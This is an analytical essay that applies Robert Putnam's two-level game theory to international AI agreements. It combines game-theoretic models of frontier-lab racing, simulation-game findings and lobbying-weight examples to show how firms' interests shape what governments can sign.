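# Two-level games in AI diplomacy: how competition among firms shapes bargaining between states

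## What a two-level game is and who plays it in AI

A two-level game is a negotiation in which a political leader needs both foreign governments to accept a deal and people at home to support it, or at least carry it out. The political scientist Robert Putnam introduced the idea in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) to explain economic summits, canal treaties and loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The idea is relevant to AI because governments have begun to negotiate over a technology that private companies build and run. If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their Chinese counterparts would have to slow their work. These companies have money, expertise and access to officials, and each has its own view of what a good agreement would contain.

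### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam starts with the aftermath of the first oil shock. In the mid-1970s, many economists wanted the United States, Germany and Japan, the three strongest Western economies, to stimulate demand together and pull the others out of the slump. The incoming Carter administration took up the plan. The Germans and the Japanese replied that careful managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts, and the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, led the complaints about how much oil America imported. Carter's energy program, meanwhile, had stalled in Congress.

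At the Bonn summit the leaders struck a package deal. Schmidt agreed to extra fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of Germany's gross national product. The Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. Carter promised to lift price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980. More surprisingly, the governments did nearly everything they had agreed to, although American oil prices reached world levels only in October 1981.

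Putnam's explanation is that each leader promised something a powerful minority in his own government already wanted. In Germany, officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry had argued privately for more stimulus, as had Social Democrats and trade unions, with an eye to the 1980 elections. The Finance Ministry, the Free Democrats in the coalition, the banks and the Bundesbank opposed them. Schmidt acted reluctant to the end but privately favored the policy. In Japan, the trade ministry, the Economic Planning Agency, business interests and some politicians of the governing party used American pressure as an argument against a stubborn Ministry of Finance. One insider at that ministry attributed the result 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics; an official at the trade ministry guessed fifty-fifty. In Washington, the economic officials wanted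 a tougher energy policy, but the president's closest political aides did not. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports.

Neither domestic politics nor foreign pressure alone can explain this outcome. In each country the faction that wanted the change was too weak to get it, and although foreign governments had been pressing for some time, their pressure would not have moved a government in which nobody agreed with it. This reading assumes that the governments would not have changed course without the summit, and Putnam concedes that such a counterfactual is hard to establish. It also draws largely on his own earlier research with C. Randall Henning and Nicholas Bayne. But the evidence about who wanted what inside each government is specific enough that the case is more than a convenient illustration.

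### Levels, ratification and win-sets

To simplify the explanation, Putnam splits such a negotiation into two stages. Level I is the bargaining between governments, which produces a tentative agreement. Level II is the bargaining inside each country over whether to accept that agreement and carry it out. In practice the stages overlap. Ministers consult their supporters before the talks open, and the expectation of defeat at home can end a deal. For example, the American and Iranian governments both seem to have favored trading arms for hostages in the 1980s, but the negotiations collapsed as soon as the public heard of them.

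Ratification connects the two levels. The term is much broader here than in law, covering any formal or informal domestic process that a country needs to endorse or implement what its negotiators agreed. A two-thirds vote in the US Senate is one example. Ratification can also fail without a parliamentary vote, as when a debtor government promises austerity to the IMF and the country's unions refuse to cooperate. The process doesn't have to be democratic. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. The broad sense is useful for AI because an agreement might never take the form of a treaty but would still depend on companies opening their data centers to inspectors.

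Both countries must approve the same text, so the people who ratify it can only accept or reject it, and any amendment reopens the talks. A country's win-set is the set of all Level I agreements that would gain the necessary support at home under that constraint. Domestic players compare a proposal with what they expect to happen if there is no agreement, not with the deal they would have written themselves. No agreement often means the status quo, but it can also mean that things get worse, and two players in the same country may expect quite different outcomes.

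An agreement has to lie inside the win-sets of all the countries that sign it. It follows that larger win-sets make agreement more likely, other things being equal. Before the Falklands war, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, and each time one capital or the other turned the text down for domestic reasons. In Putnam's view war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap at all. (Win-set size also affects who gets the better terms, since a negotiator with little room at home can sometimes use that fact to extract concessions.)

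Because ratification can fail, a government can break a promise in two ways. In voluntary defection, it breaks the promise because it benefits from doing so. Game theorists have studied this problem at length through the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In involuntary defection, the government fails to keep its promise because it lacks support at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that foreign exporters disliked, but Congress declined to ratify the change.

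The Bonn agreement fits poorly with the view that voluntary defection is the main obstacle to cooperation. The German and Japanese governments enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, and the text contained no sequencing or conditions to protect them. A simple view of incentives predicts that Carter would then have reneged, but Putnam reports that the negotiators worried about whether he could deliver. Inspections and penalties can deter a government that is tempted to cheat, but they do little for one that signs in good faith and then loses the vote. Outsiders may also struggle to tell these cases apart, because a government that has decided to cheat has good reason to blame its legislature.

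### What determines the size of a win-set

Putnam names three determinants: the preferences and coalitions of domestic players, the country's political institutions, and the strategies of the negotiators.

The less a group expects to lose if talks fail, the fewer deals it will accept. Putnam therefore expects large, self-sufficient countries to sign fewer agreements. Who participates also matters, because when a deal's benefits or harms fall mainly on a few players, those players will have special influence over ratification.

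The distribution of preferences can have a less obvious effect. Suppose a country faces two possible deals, A and B, and needs a simple majority to ratify either one. Among its constituents, 45 percent like A best, then no agreement, then B. Another 45 percent like B best, then no agreement, then A. The remaining 10 percent like B best, then A, then no agreement. In a vote against no agreement, A wins 55 percent, made up of the 45 percent who like it best and the 10 percent who prefer either deal to none. B also wins 55 percent, from the other 45 percent and the same 10 percent, so both deals are in the win-set.

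Now suppose that 90 percent rank the options A, no agreement, B, while the same 10 percent rank them B, A, no agreement. Against no agreement, A wins unanimously, but B gets only 10 percent and fails. If the foreign government will accept only B, the divided country can sign and the nearly united one cannot. A government divided at home can therefore sometimes strike more deals abroad than one committed to a single policy. Binding instructions can also do harm. The divided country would pick B over A by 55 to 45, but if its legislature therefore ordered negotiators to accept only B, it would rule out A, which it was also willing to ratify.

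The result is fragile because it depends on both the 10 percent who prefer any deal to none and the voting rule. Without that 10 percent, in a country split 50/50, neither A nor B would have a majority. If ratification required a two-thirds majority, as it does for treaties in the US Senate, both deals would fail in the divided country, where each has 55 percent support, but A would still pass in the united one.

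Whether domestic division helps an agreement also depends on what people disagree about. On some issues, everyone at home wants roughly the same thing and disagrees only about how hard to push for it. Few Americans, for instance, would have complained that the Panama Canal Treaty of the 1970s gave Panama too little. Division on such an issue means that hard-liners may block an agreement. Division helps only when domestic groups want different things, so that some of them agree with the other country. In 1978, for example, German unions wanted the same stimulus that Washington was demanding.

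Institutions are the second determinant of the win-set's size. A two-thirds rule yields a smaller win-set than a simple majority. Strong party discipline enlarges the win-set because a leader can count on more votes for a wider range of texts. Any arrangement that shields decision-makers from domestic pressure, such as an independent central bank, also enlarges it. Japan's habit of seeking the broadest possible consensus shrinks it. Countries can also change their rules. After the American Selling Price episode, Congress passed a trade act in 1974 that guaranteed a straight yes-or-no vote on the next round of trade agreements, partly to reassure foreign negotiators that it would not alter the agreed text. The act also set up committees through which industry could follow the talks.

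The third determinant is what the negotiators do. They can offer side payments, which are benefits given to a domestic or foreign player in return for accepting a deal. The Carter White House offered public works projects, among other things, to win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal Treaty. A large benefit to a whole country may do less to secure a deal than a small benefit to the few players whose votes are in doubt. Leaders can also block a deal that lies in every win-set because they do not want it. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations attached, and that Britain and France would have accepted the reservations. President Wilson refused to accept them.

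### The players in AI

In AI, as in other fields, heads of government play at both levels. Government agencies also have a stake. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from mid-2026, counts more than half a dozen on each side, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency in Washington, and the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the planning commission and the security services in Beijing. Legislatures decide whether to turn a promise into law. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, hold most of the technical knowledge and would do most of the work of complying. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the hardware that any limit on computing power would affect. Open-model firms publish models that others can download and run, so a rule about access to closed models may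 leave them unaffected or even send them customers. Lab staff can raise alarms from inside; Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a newspaper report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. Voters have influence mostly through the electoral calendar. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on a moratorium, notes that the four-year presidential cycle gives the ruling party in the United States short-term reasons to act against the country's long-term interest.

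Many of these players met on September 29, 2026, when President Trump gathered the technology companies at the White House to sign a one-page accord on AI safety. Basu reports that the signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is domestic and does not ratify any international agreement, but it shows how directly a president may deal with the firms and how differently those involved can interpret the same document. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

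In the United States, the Senate would formally have to ratify an international agreement on AI if it were a treaty, but in practice the labs would have to agree too. The government's main center for testing advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is not a licensing body, and Asia Society describes all its arrangements with the leading labs as voluntary. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before releasing them, but this is also voluntary. Under arrangements like these, an American president who promised Beijing that every frontier model would be tested would depend on the companies' consent. If a lab withdrew and Congress did not act, the United States would break the promise even if the president had meant to keep it, which is an involuntary defection.

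China has no equivalent of the Senate vote, but Asia Society gives reasons to doubt that its leaders can sign whatever they like. The foreign and commerce ministries can take part in talks but lack the authority to align the military, security, industrial and planning systems, and no single body both understands frontier models and has power across those domains. Officials who never meet a foreign negotiator may shape what reaches Xi Jinping. In a law-journal article on the US-China AI race, Wu (2025) likewise rejects the contrast between a liberal democracy and a techno-autocracy, and examines how central, local and market power interact. China therefore has a Level II, although the top leadership in Beijing can presumably override a ministry more easily than a president can override Congress. Putnam's advice to treat "the state" as a plural noun seems sound for both governments.

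### From metaphor to model

"Metaphors are not theories," Putnam wrote of the two tables, and he hoped that others would supply the mathematics. He explained that this would be difficult because the international game can change the domestic one, so modelers cannot always work out each country's preferences from its domestic politics first and then feed them into a game between states. The change can happen through reverberation, in which pressure or messages from abroad shift opinion at home, or through synergistic linkage, in which a foreign deal opens an option that domestic politics alone could not provide.

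Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, later built a formal model of the two-level game in which uncertainty can arise from domestic decision-making as well as between states. Iida (1996), in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, showed that incomplete information about what domestic players want is crucial for understanding failed ratification. A negotiator who knew exactly what would pass at home would not bring back an agreement that was bound to be rejected.

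A search found no such model for AI. Published work tends to analyze one level and hold the other fixed. At the state level, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, solves a game in which two countries agree to pause frontier AI and each watches the other for a secret advance. They can sustain cooperation as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating, meaning voluntary defection, costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Gan takes each country's payoffs as given and says the model does not solve "a joint equilibrium of domestic labs and governments". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly suggests treating the most important nations as rational actors with measurable beliefs about risk and benefit. The moratorium paper has two states as its only players and leaves the "nested games" inside them to future research.

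The literature on firms has the opposite gap, because it studies how companies affect one another and does not focus on bargaining between governments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the pace of competing labs with the pace they would keep under a common rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose new capabilities become visible to others only after a delay.

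Two other works come closer. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of how to regulate AI companies, cites Putnam for the idea that domestic regulation could help governments make commitments to one another, but it raises this in a discussion of international coordination and does not build a two-level model. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on role-playing games that include both companies and states. The games produced races between companies, races between companies with state backing, and direct races between states, which often began after a government had nationalized its developers. The games help identify possible outcomes but are weak evidence of which ones are likely, since the results depended on who was playing and a dice roll typically helped decide the ending.

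Applying the two-level idea to AI therefore means combining research on races among firms with research on bargaining between states. The account of ratification that connects the two has to come from trade, arms and environmental diplomacy, where companies were usually less central to what was being negotiated than frontier labs are now.

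## The race among firms when no agreement exists

Without an agreement, a frontier lab's prospects depend largely on how fast its rivals will move and how likely the industry is to cause a disaster before the profits arrive. A lab that expects a lucrative and fairly safe race has little reason to accept limits negotiated abroad, while one that expects ruin might accept strict ones. An analysis of the bargaining between governments therefore starts with the race among firms. This link between the race and the bargaining is an inference, not a finding of the race models.

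### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-maximizing firms would slow down without any government making them. In their model, each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its speed added up over time, so a year of racing adds one unit and a pause adds nothing.

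As the firms advance, a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the state of alignment research, or how well institutions have prepared, and neither firm can make it rise faster. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's capability. There is no risk while that capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, with a hazard rate (roughly, the chance per year, given that it has not happened yet) that stays constant or grows with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the risk immediately, because existing systems stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

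Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate r.

### When firms race and when they pace

Suppose the two firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both pace forever, they run no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β). Each firm is then worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current annual profit. If both race forever, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the firms cross the threshold immediately. With a constant hazard λ, each firm is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times its current annual profit.

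To illustrate with invented inputs, let r = 0.10, α − β = 0.08 and g = 0.5, all per year. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04), or 16.7 years of current profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.02 + λ), or 25 years at a hazard of 0.02, the same 16.7 at 0.04 and 12.5 at 0.06.

Racing and pacing are thus worth the same at a hazard of (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.04 in the example. Below this cutoff, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm can do better by changing its strategy alone), but permanent pacing is not. A firm that races from the threshold faces the same risk as under joint racing, and its rival can at most keep level with it, so it can guarantee itself the value of joint racing whatever the rival does. Below the cutoff, that value exceeds the value of pacing, so neither firm will keep to the slower speed.

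There is also an upper cutoff, at (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. The upper cutoff depends on α itself, not only on the difference α − β. If α = 0.16 and β = 0.08, it is 0.08.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
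| 0.02 | 25.0 | 16.7 | Racing only |
| 0.04 | 16.7 | 16.7 | Both (lower cutoff) |
| 0.06 | 12.5 | 16.7 | Both |
| 0.10 | 8.3 | 16.7 | Pacing only |

Each cutoff is the profit growth a firm loses by slowing down. A firm that paces briefly instead of racing gives up capability at the rate 1 − g. If its rival also slows down, the firm loses only (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, because the rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. If the rival keeps racing, the firm loses the full (1 − g)α. Slowing down is worthwhile when the hazard it avoids exceeds the relevant loss.

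A higher hazard and faster progress on safety therefore both favor pacing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.04, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.06. Greater patience (a lower r) also favors pacing, but only if the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages of a race. When the hazard rises in proportion to that distance, however, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm does.

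### Why firms may race when both would gain from pacing

At a hazard of 0.06, each firm would be worth a third more if both paced than if both raced. They may race anyway, because neither can make both firms pace by slowing down alone. If the firms are level and one races regardless, the other cannot reduce the danger, since the racing firm determines how far capability exceeds safety. With the numbers above, a firm that paced forever against a racing rival would be worth only 6.25 years of current profit, half of what it would be worth if it raced too.

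A firm with a lead has more influence, but only until its rival catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example in which the leader is on the threshold and slightly ahead, with a hazard between the two cutoffs. If the leader paces until the other firm draws level and then races, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow. If it races immediately, it earns 0.3448, about 1.5 percent more, so it races. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the leader slows down because the short period of safety is worth more than the lost lead.

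When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, the firms have a coordination problem, because each would rather pace if the other does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the same of their own companies in January 2026. The firms could solve this problem without outside enforcement if both pace and each threatens to race forever once either departs from the agreed path. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat is credible, and it sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

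Whether firms race also depends on where they start. If two evenly matched firms have already passed the threshold, pacing requires them to pause and bear the risk until safety catches up. With the example's numbers and a hazard of 0.06, they would wait at most about 3.2 years. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, both would prefer to race, even though they would have paced had they started at the threshold. A late agreement may therefore have to offer firms more than an earlier one would have. It is hard to say how late it is in reality, because the model does not include measurements of the threshold or the hazard.

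### Hidden capabilities

In the model so far, each firm can see its rival's capability, but in practice labs keep their best models internal for a while. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which a new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after a fixed lag. In this version, a firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can race unseen during the lag and build a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing later.

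Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag, while above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag. Between them, it survives only if the lag is short enough. The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on how much the firms hurt each other. With a hazard of 0.06, α = 0.16 and β = 0.08, it is about ten years. Raising α to 0.50 and β to 0.42 leaves the values of joint pacing and joint racing unchanged but cuts the longest tolerable lag to about 17 months. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Firms may still gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by admitting outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR.

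In *Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two papers, a firm that stops developing cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If firms learn of stops too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection can also do harm, because each firm would like to stop second and loses less by waiting if it will quickly learn that the other has stopped. When a firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms would have been willing to stop. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, inspections have a limit, because they can reveal what a rival has done, but a lab must also believe that the rival would respond to restraint.

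Neither model includes governments, so a firm cannot ask for a subsidy, move abroad or persuade officials to restrain its competitor. The firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits; if they cared about other people's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain. According to a footnote, the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but that would mean treating each country as a single player. The models are more useful for estimating what a lab expects without a deal than for predicting which deal its government could ratify.

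### Static models and their successors

Earlier models mostly let competitors choose only once. The best-known example is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams differ in their ability to build transformative AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's level of safety determines the risk of disaster. Every team gets zero in a disaster, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this amounts to assuming a disaster hurts them all equally. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning and pushes the others to cut theirs. More teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

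In *Racing to the precipice*, the danger is also greater when the teams know more about one another. This is compatible with the case for openness because the two models describe different situations. Teams that choose once can use information about their rivals only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, while firms that choose continuously can also use it to detect a broken promise and respond. Whether transparency helps an agreement on AI therefore depends on whether labs could act on what they learned in time.

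In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how the number of firms affects the race. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them toward speed and makes disaster more likely if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. As in the middle region of the two-firm model, racing is not good evidence that firms expect to benefit from the outcome.

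*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives the most detailed numbers. In its model, three labs each choose a constant share of their computing power to devote to capability research during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates coding and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they devote half their computing power to this research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a published scenario, not forecasts. If the risk from racing is assumed to be 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent.

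Labs move faster in a race than under the common rule because each bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds to the industry's total, and arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points under the common rule. If one lab alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves.

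The model also suggests that the White House accord of September 2026 did little to change the labs' no-agreement outcome. Its audits may improve safety, but it sets no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to limit speed would not hold. This is more pessimistic than the two-firm model, where pacing can sustain itself because labs can respond to each other over time. In Gan's model, each lab fixes its research share once and cannot punish a rival that speeds up.

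*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) also finds three regions, using a model in which developers imitate whichever behavior has the highest payoff. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and the race is short. If consistently unsafe developers face a risk of a personal setback above 78 percent, safe behavior spreads without regulation. If the risk is below 33 percent, unsafe development is better even for the group as a whole. Between these thresholds, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behavior takes over. Regulation helps only in this middle region, and it can reduce welfare when the risk is lower.

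*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges the view that a large enough danger eventually restrains competitors. It describes players who see coming second as an infinite loss, and who therefore race however large the shared catastrophe would be. A lab's managers may not see losing market share this way, but a government might see losing to a foreign rival this way. The dispute is therefore partly about what the players believe they would lose by coming second.

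There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices gave a larger immediate payoff but added to the participant's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that attitudes to risk would predict choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

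In exploratory analyses, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also chose it more often, though this pattern was statistically weaker. The result fits the idea that competitors respond to each other more than to the size of the risk. Still, the participants were not running companies, and each risked only their own payoff rather than a shared disaster.

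### Races among firms and states in simulation games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* examines role-playing games that include the governments these models omit. It covers 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. On each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided up its research effort without seeing the others' choices. Teams could also keep their moves secret. A facilitator then decided what happened. Most sessions had 8 to 12 participants, and at least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

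After the games, three facilitators separately listed the patterns they had noticed, and a colleague who had not run any sessions led them in grouping the patterns into themes. The facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 games, so the findings are experienced organizers' recollections, not counts of how often something happened.

When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They spent much of their time telling both governments how important safety was, but put most of their own research effort into capabilities and tried to get the governments to pay for safety work. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

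Governments usually joined the race by funding companies, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. The teams tended to split into national blocs. The Chinese government and its company often acted as one player, while American companies typically wanted something in return for cooperating, such as favorable regulation, and acted without their government's knowledge much more often. They often kept the final decision on deployment even after forming a partnership with Washington. In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, so a race that companies had started could lead to conflict between states.

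The few agreements to slow AI development or pursue it jointly were fragile. The facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and cheating was harder if the players had worked on verification. Usually at least one team with large research resources cheated. In one of the study's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing the frontier before safety research is complete, then continues in secret. If Washington had signed the same treaty in good faith, Microsoft's secret work would be an involuntary defection by the United States. The best outcomes came when the players recognized the problem early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict verification.

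The rules may have encouraged some of this behavior, because the teams' victory conditions made the game implicitly zero-sum. The facilitators who reported the patterns had also designed the game and judged the players' moves. The game also had no lasting role for startups, even though small companies were producing many of the leading AI systems at the time.

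## How firms' interests change what a government can sign

Firms' interests in an agreement matter only as far as their government takes them into account. Economists usually represent this influence as a weight. When a government compares a deal with no deal, a dollar an organized industry would lose may count for more than a dollar the public would gain. If strict limits would cost firms money, a government that gives those firms more weight can sign fewer strict agreements.

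### Contributions and general welfare

Grossman and Helpman (1995), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks*, took up Putnam's idea and modeled two governments that deal with each other and with lobbies at home. The countries trade many goods, and the owners of some industries have formed lobbies. Each lobby implicitly offers its own government a contribution for every possible trade policy, and the other government cannot see these offers. The two governments then set tariffs and subsidies, either separately (a trade war) or by negotiation (trade talks).

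Each government maximizes G = C + aW, where C is total contributions, W is the country's general welfare, including that of the lobbies' members, and a is the value the government puts on a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. Politicians want contributions mainly to pay for campaigns, and they care about welfare because it affects their chances of reelection.

In equilibrium, a lobby's contribution changes by the amount that a small policy change would gain or cost its industry. If the change would cost the industry $1 million, the contribution falls by $1 million. The government therefore counts the industry's loss twice, once as lost contributions and again, multiplied by a, as lost welfare. If unorganized people lose the same amount, it counts only the lost welfare. A dollar lost by an organized firm thus counts 1 + 1/a times as much as a dollar lost by unorganized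 people. This weight, θ, is 1.5 when a = 2 and 2 when a = 1. As a grows, θ approaches 1 and the government treats all dollars alike.

In a trade war, organized industries that compete with imports get higher tariffs than a government concerned only with general welfare would set. In trade talks, the governments choose policies that neither could improve on without making the other worse off, and the industry with more political power earns more than it would under free trade. An industry has more power if it is organized, if it produces more, or if its government gives less weight to general welfare relative to political contributions. When the same industry is equally powerful in both countries, the two lobbies offset each other, and prices and profits are the same as under free trade.

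In talks on AI, lobbying in one country might not offset lobbying in the other. Producers of the same good in two countries want opposite things from a tariff agreement, but American and Chinese labs could both want looser limits on development. Equal pressure on both governments would then weaken the agreement. The labs' interests would conflict on other questions, such as how much computing power each country may use. Tariffs are also only a rough stand-in for safety rules. *Trade Wars and Trade Talks Revisited* (Mehra and Bhattacharya, 2021) brings the model somewhat closer to such rules by letting governments set environmental regulations as well as trade policy.

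Evidence from trade supports the direction of the effect better than its size. In the studies that Grossman and Helpman review, industries tend to have more protection when they are economically or geographically concentrated, which presumably makes them easier to organize. But most of these studies do not account for how protection also changes an industry's characteristics, and none includes conditions abroad. There is little evidence on bargaining between governments. One study found that US tariff cuts were largest in industries where Canadian producers had the biggest share of the American market, which could reflect pressure from Canada's government.

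### A worked example

Suppose an AI agreement has a strictness x, from 0 for no limits to 10 for the tightest. In this illustration, the public gains 10x − x² and firms lose 4x compared with no agreement. The public's gain is largest at x = 5 and falls to zero at x = 10, because very strict limits would also hold back useful technology.

A government that gives firms weight θ gains 10x − x² − 4θx from signing an agreement x. This gain is at least zero when x is at most 10 − 4θ, so the government can sign any agreement up to 6 when θ = 1, up to 4 when θ = 1.5 and up to 2 when θ = 2.

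Suppose a foreign government accepts nothing below x = 3, where the public gains 21 and firms lose 12. The home government sees a net gain of 9 with θ = 1 and 3 with θ = 1.5, so a deal is possible in both cases. With θ = 2, it counts the firms' loss as 24 and sees a net loss of 3, so there is no deal, even though the public would gain more than firms would lose. The two governments can agree only if the weight θ is 1.75 or lower.

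In this example, a government's preferred strictness is always half the strictest level it can sign, or 3, 2 and 1 for the three weights. A government with θ = 1.5 would prefer an agreement at 2, but it would accept 3 or 4 if the alternative were no deal.

Now suppose the agreement also binds the firms' competitors, so that firms lose only 2x. The limit becomes 10 − 2θ, which at θ = 2 is 6 instead of 2, so the deal at 3 is possible again. A loss half as large is plausible in principle. In the two-firm race, for example, a firm that slows down alone can give up twice as much profit growth as one whose rival slows down too. Covering more firms can therefore make an agreement easier to sign.

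The firms would have to believe that their competitors will comply. If they doubted it, they would expect to lose between 2x and 4x. At θ = 2, a deal at 3 is possible only if they expect to lose no more than 3.5x. Better inspections could therefore widen a government's win-set at home as well as reassure the other government.

The example also illustrates a criticism of Putnam by Mayer (1992), who argues in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations* that focusing on the size of win-sets neglects their location. If the home government can sign anything from 0 to 4, it can reach a deal with a government that accepts only 3 to 4, but not with one that accepts anything from 5 to 8. Mayer adds that a large overlap may delay agreement, because each side holds out for the end it prefers, while a small overlap whose location is well known leaves little to argue over.

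### Which firms lose, and compared with what

The firms' loss of 4x is measured against the outcome without an agreement, which depends on the race. With the numbers used earlier for the two-firm race, an enforced slowdown would lower each firm's value by a third if the hazard is 0.02 per year, but raise it by a third if the hazard is 0.06.

In the second case, firms gain from the agreement, so their influence helps it. If they gained 1x instead of losing 4x, a government with θ = 2 could sign any agreement on the scale. It would prefer a strictness of 6, above the 5 that is best for the public. Lobbying by firms can therefore lead to stricter limits, even ones that are too strict for everyone else.

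The concentration of losses matters because θ applies only to organized interests. In the model of trade talks, politicians don't take the time to hear offers from individuals with little at stake, who can influence policy only as voters. Putnam similarly suggests that domestic politics matters more in trade talks than in monetary ones partly because more of the people affected by monetary policy stay out of the debate. A limit on frontier AI would impose large losses on a few labs and their suppliers, while nearly everyone would share the benefit of a lower risk of disaster.

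Suppose half of the 4x loss falls on small businesses that have no lobby. At θ = 2, the government's limit then rises from 2 to 4, although the total loss is the same. If the people who benefit were as well organized as the firms, the limit would be 6 at any θ, because the government would give both sides the same extra weight.

Market leaders and followers may also disagree. A cap on the most advanced models would stop a leader from pulling ahead but might let a follower catch up. Suppose the leader loses 6x and the follower gains 2x, again a total loss of 4x. A government with θ = 2 can then sign nothing if only the leader lobbies, but anything up to 8 if only the follower does.

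| Case at θ = 2 | Strictest agreement the government can sign | Is a deal at 3 possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Organized firms lose 4x | 2 | No |
| Competitors are bound too, and firms lose 2x | 6 | Yes |
| Firms lose 4x, but half of it falls on unorganized ones | 4 | Yes |
| Leader loses 6x, follower gains 2x, only the leader lobbies | 0 | No |
| Leader loses 6x, follower gains 2x, only the follower lobbies | 8 | Yes |

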